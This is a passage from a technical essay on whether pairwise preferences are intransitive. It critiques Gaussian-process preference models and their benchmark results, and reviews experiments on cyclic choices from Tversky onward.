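These errors hardly affect predictions. The slope of the logistic function is at most ¼, so an error of 0.2 in g changes a probability by at most five percentage points. The errors matter more when a researcher counts the cycles in a fitted model and treats the count as a fact about people's preferences.

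### Noise and causes

A universal kernel can reproduce a cycle that arose by chance as easily as a real one. If the officer judges each pair once, the GPGP can fit any of the eight possible sets of answers, so a good fit isn't evidence of a cycle. Repeating the questions gives better evidence. If the three applicants were equally good and every answer were a coin toss, the chance of getting the same cycle in all three rounds would be 1 in 256.

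Even unlimited repetition would not reveal why a cycle arises. Imagine that three officers share the work, with these rankings:

- Anna, Ben, Clara
- Ben, Clara, Anna
- Clara, Anna, Ben

One of three officers, chosen at random, answers each question. Two of them prefer Anna to Ben, two prefer Ben to Clara, and two prefer Clara to Anna, so each of these answers has probability 2/3. A single officer who leans towards the same cycle with probability 2/3 on each question would produce identical data. The preference function is the same in both cases, with g = 0.69 around the cycle, even though each of the three officers has transitive preferences. An analyst could distinguish the two cases by recording who gave each answer, but not by choosing a better kernel.

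### From existence to learning

The main limitation, which Waegeman and colleagues acknowledge, is that their theorem shows that an approximating function exists, but not how likely the training data are to be good enough to find it. Universality is also not a reason to choose the GPGP over other flexible models, because other models have it too. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Approximation of relation functions and attention mechanisms*, prove that inner products of two neural networks can approximate any continuous relation, although the number of neurons in their bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

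A function that a kernel can represent may still be very improbable under the prior. In the room temperature example, with a lengthscale of 2 degrees, if someone's utility is 1 at 20 degrees and −1 at 22, Laplace's approximation assigns these two values a penalty, ½ fᵀK⁻¹f, of 2.5. If the utility instead drops from 1 to −1 between 20 and 20.2 degrees, the penalty is 200. Complete indifference has no penalty of this kind, but every comparison adds ln 2, or 0.69, to its total. The person would therefore have to answer at least 290 questions before the steep utility scored better than indifference, while five could be enough for the gentler one.

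More flexible models also have more free parameters. A utility over 30 items has 29, because adding the same constant to all 30 values changes nothing. A general skew-symmetric relation has 435, one for each pair of items. Low-rank skew-symmetric matrices lie in between, with 57 for rank two and 110 for rank four.

Suppose that the 30 items are about equally good, that people compare every pair equally often, and that we want a standard error of five percentage points on each probability. The Bradley–Terry model needs about 2,900 comparisons. If every pair has its own free probability, we need 100 comparisons per pair, or 43,500 in total. That is 15 times as many, which is the ratio of the 435 pair probabilities to the 29 free parameters in Bradley–Terry.

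These counts assume that the items have no features. When a kernel links similar items, they overstate how much the model has to learn. Pahikkala, Viljanen and colleagues use a better measure, the effective dimension:

D = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + λ).

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel, given how often each pair comes up, and λ is the regularisation strength. Each eigenvalue belongs to one independent pattern of preferences and is large if preferences vary a lot along that pattern under the prior. A pattern adds almost 1 to D if its eigenvalue is far above λ and almost 0 if it is far below. In a GP, λ corresponds to the noise variance divided by the number of comparisons, so D grows as comparisons accumulate. The part of a model's error caused by noisy answers grows roughly in proportion to D.

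The table compares the PGP and the GPGP in two cases. In the first, the 30 items are unrelated. In the second, items have a single normally distributed feature, and the base kernel is a squared exponential whose lengthscale equals the feature's standard deviation. The noise is Gaussian, with variance equal to the average prior variance of a preference.

| Items | Model | D, 100 comparisons | D, 1,000 comparisons |
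|---|---|---|---|
| 30 unrelated items | PGP | 22 | 28 |
| 30 unrelated items | GPGP | 81 | 303 |
| One smooth feature | PGP | 5 | 7 |
| One smooth feature | GPGP | 9 | 17 |

After 1,000 comparisons, the GPGP has about eleven times the effective dimension of the PGP for unrelated items, but only a little over twice as much with one smooth feature. Smoothness therefore removes most of the extra effective dimension that comes from allowing cycles, at least when there are few features. The gap widens again as features are added, because g depends on the features of two items and f on those of only one.

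Skew-symmetry, by contrast, reduces the effective dimension without any loss. For 30 unrelated items, it reduces the number of free values from 900 (one for every ordered pair, including each item with itself) to 435. Pahikkala, Viljanen and colleagues prove that antisymmetrising a kernel never increases its effective dimension, but they warn that it can increase the bias that regularisation causes. Their theorem also implies that, if both orders of a pair are equally likely, this bias stays the same for the product kernel behind the GPGP, because swapping the items in both pairs leaves that kernel unchanged.

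The benefit is largest when data are scarce. In a simulation of competing species with 1,200 training pairs, Waegeman and colleagues found a mean squared error of 0.01067 with the skew-symmetric kernel and 0.01082 with the unrestricted one. In a separate test, they predicted how many words two documents had in common, which is a symmetric relation. With only 100 training pairs, building in the symmetry almost halved the error.

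### What a guarantee about learning needs

*Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* (2008) gives a general theory of how quickly a GP's posterior concentrates around the true function. To get within ε of the truth, the number of observations must be large compared with two quantities. The first is the smallest squared norm of any function in the kernel's space within ε of the truth. The second measures how improbable it is, under the prior, that the GP stays within ε of zero everywhere. Universality ensures that the first quantity is finite for every ε, but it can still be very large, as it is for the steep utility.

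The theory covers yes-or-no answers that depend on the GP through a fixed logistic or probit function, and the inputs can be pairs of items. Together with the theorem for compact spaces, it implies that a GPGP with a fixed universal base kernel eventually learns any continuous preference function, provided that the answers are independent, the likelihood is correct and the posterior is exact. Accuracy is averaged over the kinds of pairs people are asked about. If nobody ever compares applicants like Anna with applicants like Clara, the model may never learn which of the two people prefer, and so whether the preferences form a cycle.

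Convergence rates require more assumptions. Ryzhov proves them for a model with a single utility on a compact, convex domain, with probit noise and a specific rule for choosing pairs. The true utility must belong to the kernel's space, up to a constant, whereas universality only requires the space to contain functions arbitrarily close to it. For example, a utility that peaks at 20 degrees and falls in a straight line on either side fails Ryzhov's condition for the squared exponential kernel, because every function in that kernel's space is infinitely smooth. Functions in the space can still approximate the sharp peak as closely as we like.

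The guaranteed rate also worsens quickly with the number of features. Take the Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, a common choice that allows rougher functions than the squared exponential. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Ryzhov's bound implies the following:

| Features | Guaranteed shortfall after n comparisons | Increase in n needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 2 | n^(−3/14) | 25 times |
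| 4 | n^(−1/18) | 260,000 times |

With five or more features, the theorem no longer applies to this kernel. These are upper bounds, so a model may learn much faster in practice, but the guarantee for four features is of little use. A general preference function has twice as many inputs, so a similar bound for the GPGP would probably weaken with even fewer features.

Lee and Chen model items without features, assuming a matrix of approximately low rank instead of transitivity. They prove that if people compare a share p of the pairs among n items, the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√(np), and no method can improve on this rate in general. Under strong stochastic transitivity, with one comparison of every pair, Shah and colleagues obtained a rate close to 1/n. Going from 100 items to 10,000 would therefore reduce the error by a factor of about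 100 with transitivity and 10 without it, if the complexity of the matrix stayed the same.

Part of that advantage is hard to obtain in practice, because the method that achieves the faster rate has to search through possible orderings of the items, which takes far too long when there are many items. The practical method that Shah and colleagues analyse for all strongly transitive patterns has a guaranteed rate of only 1/√n, the same as Lee and Chen's. A Bradley–Terry model is fast to compute, but it achieves the faster rate only if its stronger assumption holds.

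Lee and Chen's result also shows that such a guarantee requires people to compare all pairs at roughly similar rates. The share of pairs compared must be at least of the order of log(n)/n, where n is the number of items. With 1,000 items, that is about 0.7% of the pairs, or seven comparisons per item. Well below this threshold, the items are likely to split into groups with no comparisons between them.

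A wrong likelihood can mislead a model even when coverage is perfect. Suppose a person has a utility and follows the Bradley–Terry model, but clicks at random on one question in five. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, the true probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C are 73%, 73% and 88%. Random clicking moves them closer to 50%, giving 68%, 68% and 80%. With unlimited data, a GPGP that assumes logistic answers would estimate g(A, B) and g(B, C) as 0.78 each and g(A, C) as 1.42. The first two add up to 1.55 before rounding, not 1.42, so the preferences fail the test for rankability although the person has a utility. Random clicks cannot produce a lasting cycle, however, because they never change which of two options wins more often.

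## Which models predict comparisons better

The GPGP can represent more relations than the PGP but has more to learn from the same answers, so experiments are needed to show which predicts better. Chau and colleagues found that the GPGP predicted better on all four of their real datasets. They concluded that violations of rankability are probably ubiquitous in real preference data, but their own baselines and later work give reasons to doubt this.

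### Simulated preferences

Chau and colleagues began with simulations in which they controlled how far preferences departed from a single utility. They gave each of 30 items five features and randomly assigned the items to one, two or five hidden groups. Each pair of groups, including a group paired with itself, had its own random utility, so comparisons within group 1 used a different utility from comparisons between groups 1 and 2. With more than one group, this can produce cycles. The average of each feature also differed between groups, so a model could partly infer which utility applied.

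The researchers trained each model on 70% of the comparisons and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times at several levels of sparsity. They compared the PGP and the GPGP with two baselines, a logistic regression and an ordinary GP classifier, both trained on every pair in both orders. As the number of groups grew, the PGP and the logistic regression became much less accurate, while the accuracy of the GPGP and the GP classifier stayed fairly steady. The GPGP did best on average, but the PGP did best when there was one group and few comparisons.

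Benavoli and colleagues reran this simulation but gave each feature its own lengthscale, whereas Chau and colleagues had used one lengthscale for all features. With one group, the PGP now beat both the GPGP and the GP classifier. With two groups, and therefore three utilities, they also generated a second set of answers, in which the simulated person named a winner only if all three utilities agreed. ChoiceGP learned from these answers and was more accurate than the other models, which learned from forced choices. This comparison is uneven, because ChoiceGP had more informative answers to learn from. ChoiceGP's accuracy rose with the number of utilities up to three, then stayed level.

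### Contests and citations

The real data of Chau and colleagues came from four sources:

- 104 contests between 35 male Cape dwarf chameleons, with physical measurements as features
- 100 contests between 77 male flat lizards, with 18 measurements each
- 19 seasons of American football, with a separate model for each season and the five most informative of 18 team statistics
- 1,000 citations among 1,025 computer science papers, with 128 numbers summarising each title and abstract, where the citing paper counts as the winner

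The table shows the share of held-out results that each model predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Data | GPGP | PGP | GP classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleons | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Lizards | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Football | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Citations | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The GPGP's lead over the PGP was statistically significant on every dataset except the lizards. However, the test probably overstated the significance, because it treated the 20 splits as independent when each reshuffled the same results. The samples were also small, with about 31 contests in each chameleon test set, so a single contest changed the accuracy by about three percentage points.

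The PGP scores 0.51 on two of the datasets, which is hardly better than guessing. Chau and colleagues attribute its poor result on the chameleons to preferences that no single ranking fits. The logistic regression provides a check on this explanation.

### The logistic regression is a utility model

Chau and colleagues present training on both orders as a way to extend any classifier to preferences without assuming rankability. For logistic regression, it has the opposite effect. The regression gives a pair the score

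s(x, y) = a · x + b · y + c,

where a and b are lists of weights and c is a constant. Every contest appears twice in the training data, once as (x, y) with its result and once as (y, x) with the opposite result.

Now replace a with −b, b with −a, and c with −c. The new score for (x, y) is −b · x − a · y − c, which equals −s(y, x). The new weights therefore fit the first copy of each contest exactly as well as the old weights fitted the second copy, and the reverse is also true. The total fit stays the same, and so does any penalty that treats all the weights alike. With the usual squared penalty there is only one best set of weights, so the replacement must leave it unchanged. This means that b = −a and c = 0, and the score becomes

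s(x, y) = a · (x − y) = f(x) − f(y), where f(x) = a · x.

This is a Bradley–Terry model whose utility is a weighted sum of the features. It can't represent a cycle, and it satisfies the test for rankability exactly. Chau and colleagues also average the predictions for the two orders, which changes nothing because the predictions already agree.

The most accurate model on the football data assumes a utility. On the chameleon data, one model that assumes a utility beat another, the PGP, by 20 percentage points, so the assumption can't explain that gap.

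The PGP could also have learned almost the same rule. When the lengthscale ℓ is much larger than the distances between items, the preference kernel with a squared exponential base is approximately

(u − u') · (v − v') / ℓ²,

which is the kernel of a linear utility. A linear utility was therefore within the PGP's reach on both datasets. Its near-random results suggest that something went wrong in the fitting, such as the choice of a single lengthscale for all features. If so, the 27-point gap between the GPGP and the PGP on the chameleons says little about whether chameleon contests run in cycles.

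### How much the fitting matters

The GP classifier shows roughly how large such fitting effects can be. The squared exponential kernel on the joined features of two items equals k(u, v) k(u', v'), the product kernel from which the GPGP's kernel is derived. The argument for the logistic regression applies here too, so the best-fitting function is skew-symmetric, as it is for regularised least squares. For skew-symmetric functions, the classifier's objective is exactly twice the GPGP's, because the doubled data double the data-fit term and the norm under the product kernel doubles the penalty.

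With the same lengthscale and Laplace's approximation, the two models therefore predict the same winner for every pair. But the GPGP was ahead by six points on the chameleons, five on the lizards, one on football and four on citations. These differences must come from the lengthscale or other fitting details. For instance, fitting the lengthscale to doubled data treats the data as if they contained twice as much evidence.

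The GPGP's three-point lead over the PGP on the lizard dataset is smaller than this effect. Its eight-point lead on the citation dataset is larger, but that dataset has a different problem.

### Do violations of rankability show up everywhere?

Two of the four datasets are about animal contests, one is about sport and one is about citations. None records anyone choosing between options, so even if all four violated rankability, they would be evidence about people's preferences only by analogy.

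Citations should contain almost no cycles, because a paper can normally cite only papers that already exist. Citations therefore nearly always run from newer to older papers, and publication date is an almost perfect utility. The GPGP still beat the PGP on this data, so better predictions from the GPGP are not reliable evidence of cycles.

One possible reason is that the models were given the words in a paper but not its date. Suppose a model is given only the topic of each paper. Papers on topic A appeared in 2002, 2004 and 2009, papers on topic B in 2001, 2006 and 2008, and papers on topic C in 2003, 2005 and 2007. These years follow the numbers on the three dice described earlier. A random paper on topic A is newer than one on topic B with probability 5/9, and the same is true of B over C and of C over A. The best predictions from topics alone therefore form a cycle, even though the dates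 themselves are ordered. The same could happen with chameleons if the measurements capture only part of what makes an animal win.

Chau and colleagues also used the average clustering coefficient, a measure from network science, to gauge how far each dataset is from a ranking. The coefficient measures how often two opponents of the same competitor have also met each other, so it counts triangles of contests whether or not the results form a cycle. It takes its highest value, 1, in a complete round-robin tournament where the stronger player always wins, even though there are no cycles. If four players meet in only four matches, and each player beats the next one around a circle, the coefficient is 0.

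If pairs met at random, the coefficient would be close to the share of possible pairs that have met. The measure therefore depends heavily on the schedule.

| Data | Share of possible pairs that met | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleons | 17% | 0.33 |
| Lizards | 3% | 0.07 |
| Football | 43% | 0.54 |
| Citations | 0.2% | 0.11 |

The linear utility did best on the football data, which Chau and colleagues call highly non-rankable. A more useful measure would be the share of triangles that are cycles, which would be 25% if every result were a coin toss and 0% if every result followed a single ranking.

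### Preferences made from measurements

Benavoli and colleagues also compared the models on the five engineering and science datasets whose three measured outputs served as utilities. ChoiceGP's training data included a winner for a pair only when all three outputs favored the same item. The PGP and the GPGP need a winner for every pair, so the researchers decided the remaining pairs either by choosing the item that was better on two of the three outputs or by tossing a coin.

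| Data | ChoiceGP | PGP, majority | GPGP, majority | PGP, coin | GPGP, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| EDM (machining) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Jura (soil) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Slump (concrete) | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Vehicle safety | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The PGP and the GPGP performed almost equally well. Across the five datasets, the PGP averaged 0.872 and the GPGP 0.866 under the majority rule, and 0.810 and 0.792 respectively with coin tosses. The large gaps that Chau and colleagues found did not appear. The GP classifier was within one point of the GPGP in nine of the ten comparisons, as we would expect from the argument about doubled data.

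The majority rule should have given the GPGP a chance to do better, because it can create persistent cycles, as it did with the three officers who shared the work. But such cycles are rare. With three unrelated outputs, only one in 18 sets of three items would form a cycle, and even with a very large number of unrelated outputs, only about 9% would. A model that can't represent these cycles therefore loses little accuracy, and the GPGP may lose as much accuracy because it has more to learn.

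ChoiceGP was the most accurate model in every comparison except the one on the concrete data under the majority rule. However, it had to predict whether the answer would be one item, the other or "incomparable", while the other models had to predict winners decided by a majority or a coin toss. No model can predict coin tosses, so some of ChoiceGP's lead comes from this difference in labels. The results support collecting "incomparable" answers when people can give them, but they don't show that ChoiceGP would be the most accurate on ordinary forced choices.

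Another experiment in the same paper also shows how much fitting matters. Benavoli and colleagues compared ChoiceGP with ChoiceNN, an earlier neural network that uses the same dominance rule, on ten simulated problems in which each choice was from a set of ten options. ChoiceGP did significantly better because ChoiceNN often failed to find utilities that agreed with its training data.

### Species, games and search engines

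The strongest candidates for real cycles lie outside human preference. Waegeman and colleagues used the ecological model described earlier to simulate 400 species with ten limiting factors each. Their skew-symmetric kernel had a mean squared error of 0.01067, compared with 0.02795 for always predicting the average. But they didn't test the preference kernel, so the experiment doesn't show how much allowing cycles improved the predictions.

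We can calculate how well a utility would have done by using ½ plus the difference between two species' average scores as the predicted probability. For ten independent factors with uniformly distributed scores, this rule has an expected squared error of 1/120, or about 0.0083, which is lower than the skew-symmetric kernel achieved after learning from 1,200 pairs. The simulated probabilities were somewhat more spread out than the calculation assumes, so the true error might be a little higher. Even so, a simple utility accounts for about two thirds of the variation between pairs in this simulation, which is known for its cycles.

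Games provide real data. In 2016 Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed the blade-chest model, which gives each player a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defence, as well as an ordinary strength γ. In one version, described in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, the preference function is

g(x, y) = y_blade · x_chest − y_chest · x_blade + γ(x) − γ(y).

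The blade-chest model becomes the Bradley–Terry model when all its vectors are zero. With vectors of length d, its first two terms consist of d pieces of the form a(x) b(y) − b(x) a(y), the same pieces that make up the matrix of a GPGP. The blade-chest model learns the coordinates from match results alone, while the GPGP derives them from features, so the blade-chest model can't predict results for a player who hasn't played yet.

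A second version uses distances, so a player gains an advantage when their blade is close to the opponent's chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) shows how two dimensions are enough for rock-paper-scissors, by placing each option's blade at the same point as the chest of the option it defeats. Rock's blade is therefore at the same point as scissors' chest.

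According to Chau and colleagues, Chen and Joachims found substantial intransitivity in data from online video games. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) also notes that several datasets have shown the limits of modelling each player with a single strength. These findings are plausible because game designers often build in counters, where one character or strategy is good against a second and bad against a third. They are weaker evidence about a person choosing between laptops, because laptops don't compete with each other.

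Comparisons between search engines' ranking functions are closer to human preference, because they reflect what users find useful. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) reports that cases without a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other, arise regularly in practice. It also describes realistic situations in which the chance of having one falls rapidly as the number of ranking functions grows. Without a Condorcet winner, many algorithms for choosing the best option by comparison may never reach a decision. Zoghi and colleagues therefore look for a Copeland winner, an option that beats the largest number of others, which always exists.

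Part of this decline is expected simply because there are more options. If a coin toss decided which option in each pair was better, the chance that one option beat all the others would be 75% with three options and 2% with ten. So when many ranking functions are almost equally good, small, haphazard differences can leave no overall winner. Zoghi and colleagues also found that the Copeland winner usually loses to only a few others, which suggests that the order is often roughly right.

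*Active Evaluation* (2022), however, examined human comparisons of systems that generate text, and in every dataset one system beat all the others. There could still be cycles among the remaining systems, but the result shows that comparison data don't generally lack an overall winner.

### A comparison on people's choices

*An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (Cao, Nock and Davis, 2026) compared four models using survey data from 822 people, each of whom had made 16 choices between two energy policies. The policies differed in their sources of electricity, monthly bill, climate emissions and health-related pollution. For each person, the models learned from ten choices and predicted the other six.

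Two of the models assume a utility: a logistic model with a linear utility, and an additive model that sums a smooth curve for each attribute. The other two, a neural network and a GP, can represent cycles. Of the six choices, the neural network and the linear model most often got five or six right, the GP four or five, and the additive model three or four. The linear model picked winners about as well as the neural network, but its probabilities were poor. It was badly overconfident, and for 642 of the 822 people it gave at least one choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The GP's kernel did not guarantee that swapping two policies would reverse the preference, which put it at a disadvantage.

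Cao and colleagues also simulated five ways of choosing, one of which, the lexicographic semiorder, resembles the admissions officer's rule. With 300 training choices and 2 to 15 attributes, the neural network best predicted choices made by this rule. With four attributes and at most 100 training choices, the additive model did best, although no utility function can represent the cycles that the rule allows.

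The reason may be that the rule rarely produces cycles. Suppose options have two attributes with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the person decides by the second attribute whenever scores on the first differ by no more than 0.2, the threshold used in the simulation. Only about 1.5% of random sets of three options then form a cycle. Cycles this rare will hardly affect the results of a test on random pairs, even when the person follows the officer's rule exactly.

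Many new comparisons don't test the assumption of transitivity. *DT-PBO* (2025), for example, replaces the GP with a decision tree that is easier to interpret and tests both on eight standard functions, but every model in the comparison assumes a single utility and therefore transitive preferences.

### A test that would isolate cycles

The models in all these experiments differ in more than whether they allow cycles. The GPGP also drops additivity, so it can fit data better than the PGP even when the data have a clear order, as in the earlier example where Anna beats Ben, Ben beats Clara and Anna beats Clara, all with g = 1.

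Splitting g into two parts doesn't remove the problem. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses one part that comes from scores and one that runs around cycles, and its model includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. In the example, the best-fitting scores are 2/3 for Anna, 0 for Ben and −2/3 for Clara. They leave a cyclic part of 1/3, running from Anna to Ben to Clara and back to Anna, even though Anna is clearly first and Clara clearly last.

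A fair test needs a transitive model that is as flexible as possible about strengths. Shah and colleagues studied one candidate, the class of all strongly transitive patterns, but it still excludes some patterns with a clear order, such as probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60. A wider class is

g(x, y) = s(x, y) (f(x) − f(y)),

where s is positive and s(x, y) = s(y, x). The utility f decides who wins, and s sets the strength separately for each pair. For a finite set of items without ties, this form covers every preference function without cycles and none with them. If a GPGP predicts better than a well-fitted model of this kind, with enough data for both, cycles are the remaining explanation.

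The data would have to include many answers from the same person to the same questions, so that the models could be tested on repetitions they hadn't seen. The score should be the log probability of the answers, because it also reflects how accurately a model predicts the strength of each preference. Suppose a person's preferences form a cycle in which each item beats the next 60% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry model predicts 50% for all three pairs. The best model in the wider transitive class predicts two pairs exactly and gives 50% for the third, which removes two thirds of the general model's apparent lead over Bradley–Terry.

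The rest is hard to detect. Each pair would need about 150 repetitions for the data to favour the cycle by a factor of 20, or 27 if each item beat the next 73% of the time. The energy survey asked each person only 16 questions in total, and the chameleons fought 104 contests among 595 possible pairs.

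## Whether people's judgements are cyclic or only noisy

Experimenters have looked for cycles in people's choices since the 1950s, and they still disagree about how many they have found. Cycles are hard to interpret because people with transitive preferences also produce them when their answers are noisy.

### How often noise alone makes a cycle

Suppose a person's utilities for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is logistic. The person picks A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.73, and A over C with probability 0.88. If they judge each pair once, the chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or 6.4%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, which is also 6.4%. About 13% of such triples therefore show a cycle, compared with 25% when the three options are equally good.

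One remedy is to ask about each pair several times and take the majority answer. The table gives the chance that the majority answers form a cycle.

| Judgements per pair | Utilities 2, 1, 0 | Utilities 0.2, 0.1, 0 | Equal utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 25% | 25% |
| 21 | 0.01% | 23% | 25% |

Repeating comparisons works well when the options clearly differ, but hardly helps when they are close. Experiments on cycles tend to use close options, so a count of majority cycles may reflect little more than how hard the choices were.

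Another approach is to compare how often cycles occur in each direction. With Bradley–Terry noise, both directions are always equally likely, so an excess of one looks like evidence of a real cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) lists several studies that used this comparison. However, the comparison tests additivity as well as transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has a probability of 21% and its reverse 4%, even though A clearly ranks first and C last.

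### Tversky's gambles

Several experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s found no significant cycles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce them. He made five gambles, in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between the first and last by the chance of winning, which would produce a cycle.

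Eighteen Harvard students took a screening session, and the eight whose answers followed this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weeks, each judged every pair 20 times. One student chose the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that majority choices are transitive. Six of the eight students violated it, five significantly by his test.

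In Tversky's second experiment, students compared pairs of college applicants. Fifteen of 36 students passed the screening, and he set the gaps between applicants to suit each student's apparent threshold for ignoring a difference in ability. On average, 31% of triples violated weak stochastic transitivity, compared with the 20% expected from the best-fitting transitive probabilities. Each student judged each pair only three times, too few for the significance test he had used on the gambles. None of the 15 realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few asked to see the record.

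Tversky tested whether reliable cycles could be produced. His results don't show how common cycles are, because he selected people who seemed likely to show them. He also tried the screening questions on 36 new students, using three sets of gambles. Thirteen passed with the original set, six when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the payoffs were closer together. If all 36 had answered by tossing coins, five or six would have been expected to pass.

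In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a fault in Tversky's significance test. It used the standard chi-square distribution, which does not apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best-fitting probabilities lie on their boundary. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, only one of the violations was significant after the correction. They found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but did not consider that a person's ranking might change from one answer to the next.

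### Cycles made by pooling

If three raters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, their pooled preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a two-thirds majority. The same happened with the three admissions officers who shared the work. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

Keeping each rater's answers separate prevents cycles that come from pooling different people's rankings, but one person's answers can also form a cycle if their ranking changes between occasions. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student's adviser always chooses the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and the three buildings give the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Over a term, her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though her ranking on each day is transitive.

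Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a mixture model, in which every answer follows some transitive ranking but the ranking can change between answers. No ranking can agree with all three of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so each ranking agrees with at most two. Averaging over rankings gives

p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2.

This is called the triangle inequality, and it must hold for every three options, in either direction. With up to five options and forced choices, the model imposes no other restrictions. Condorcet's raters reach the limit exactly. A cycle in which each option beats the next 73% of the time has a sum of 2.19, which exceeds it.

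Choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and still violate the inequality. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time, the majorities are transitive, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. Mistakes can cause such a violation. If a person always prefers A to B and B to C, but picks the wrong option in 5% of choices between A and B, 5% between B and C, and 25% between A and C, the sum is 2.15.

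When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six exceeded the limit, but only one significantly and another borderline. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged every pair 20 times in three sets of gambles: Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Only two of the 54 datasets violated the mixture model significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. But both came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01, so chance is a less convincing explanation for that student.

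Other data gave similar results. Four of 107 datasets that pooled answers across people violated the model significantly, and none of the five people in an experiment with many repetitions did. The highest rate, four out of 12, was in birds. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same test to people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing options, using 15 choices per pair. It reports that a person can be very inconsistent from one answer to the next without having cyclic preferences.

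### Errors around a stable preference

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak, but shows that the triangle inequality can miss them. For example, a person might judge all three pairs in each of 100 rounds, giving answers that form a cycle in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in the other 34. The totals for each pair are almost the same as those of Condorcet's raters and satisfy the inequality, although every round is a cycle. To detect this, a researcher has to look at the three answers from each round together.

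Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's true preferences may be cyclic but stay fixed within a round, and that each pair has its own error probability e. Asking about each pair twice per round gives an estimate of e, because the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree 18% of the time, e is 10%. The model can then estimate how many people have truly cyclic preferences and how many only appear to because of errors.

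Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave 327 people gambles like Tversky's, with prizes 100 times as large. Using three of the gambles, they estimated that about 1% of people had a truly cyclic pattern. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, found about 3% violations among 220 people who judged each pair four times. Both figures describe underlying preferences, after allowing for error.

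The two groups disagree mainly about whether a person's answers to repeated questions are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues' test treats them as independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Birnbaum compared the rounds of their experiment and found that 15 of the 18 students answered less consistently between rounds that were further apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) object that Birnbaum's tests of independence have unknown false-positive rates and give results that do not replicate within the same person.

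One student in that experiment shows why the choice of method matters. The student preferred gamble C to B 80% of the time, D to C 85% and E to D 90%, but E to B only 20%. The full cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds (60%), whereas independent draws from transitive rankings could produce it in at most 32% of rounds on average. Yet the test of the mixture model gave this student a p-value of 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Birnbaum is also cautious about this case, because there were five ways to pick four of the five gambles, which made a cycle more likely to appear by chance.

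### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) try to settle the question in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* by using how long people take to answer. They start with a skew-symmetric preference function g, as the GPGP does, and add noise that averages zero but can otherwise take almost any form. They also assume that people answer faster when the noisy strength of preference is further from zero. They prove that a person truly prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the person chooses x within the limit at least as often as y, and more often for at least one limit.

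Suppose, for example, that the first, second and third places in each of Condorcet's rankings have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Two of the rankings put A one step above B, and the third puts B two steps above A. The minority answer, B over A, reflects the stronger preference, so it should come faster, and the condition for preferring A fails. If the majority answer meets the condition on all three pairs, a person whose rankings change in this way can't explain the answers.

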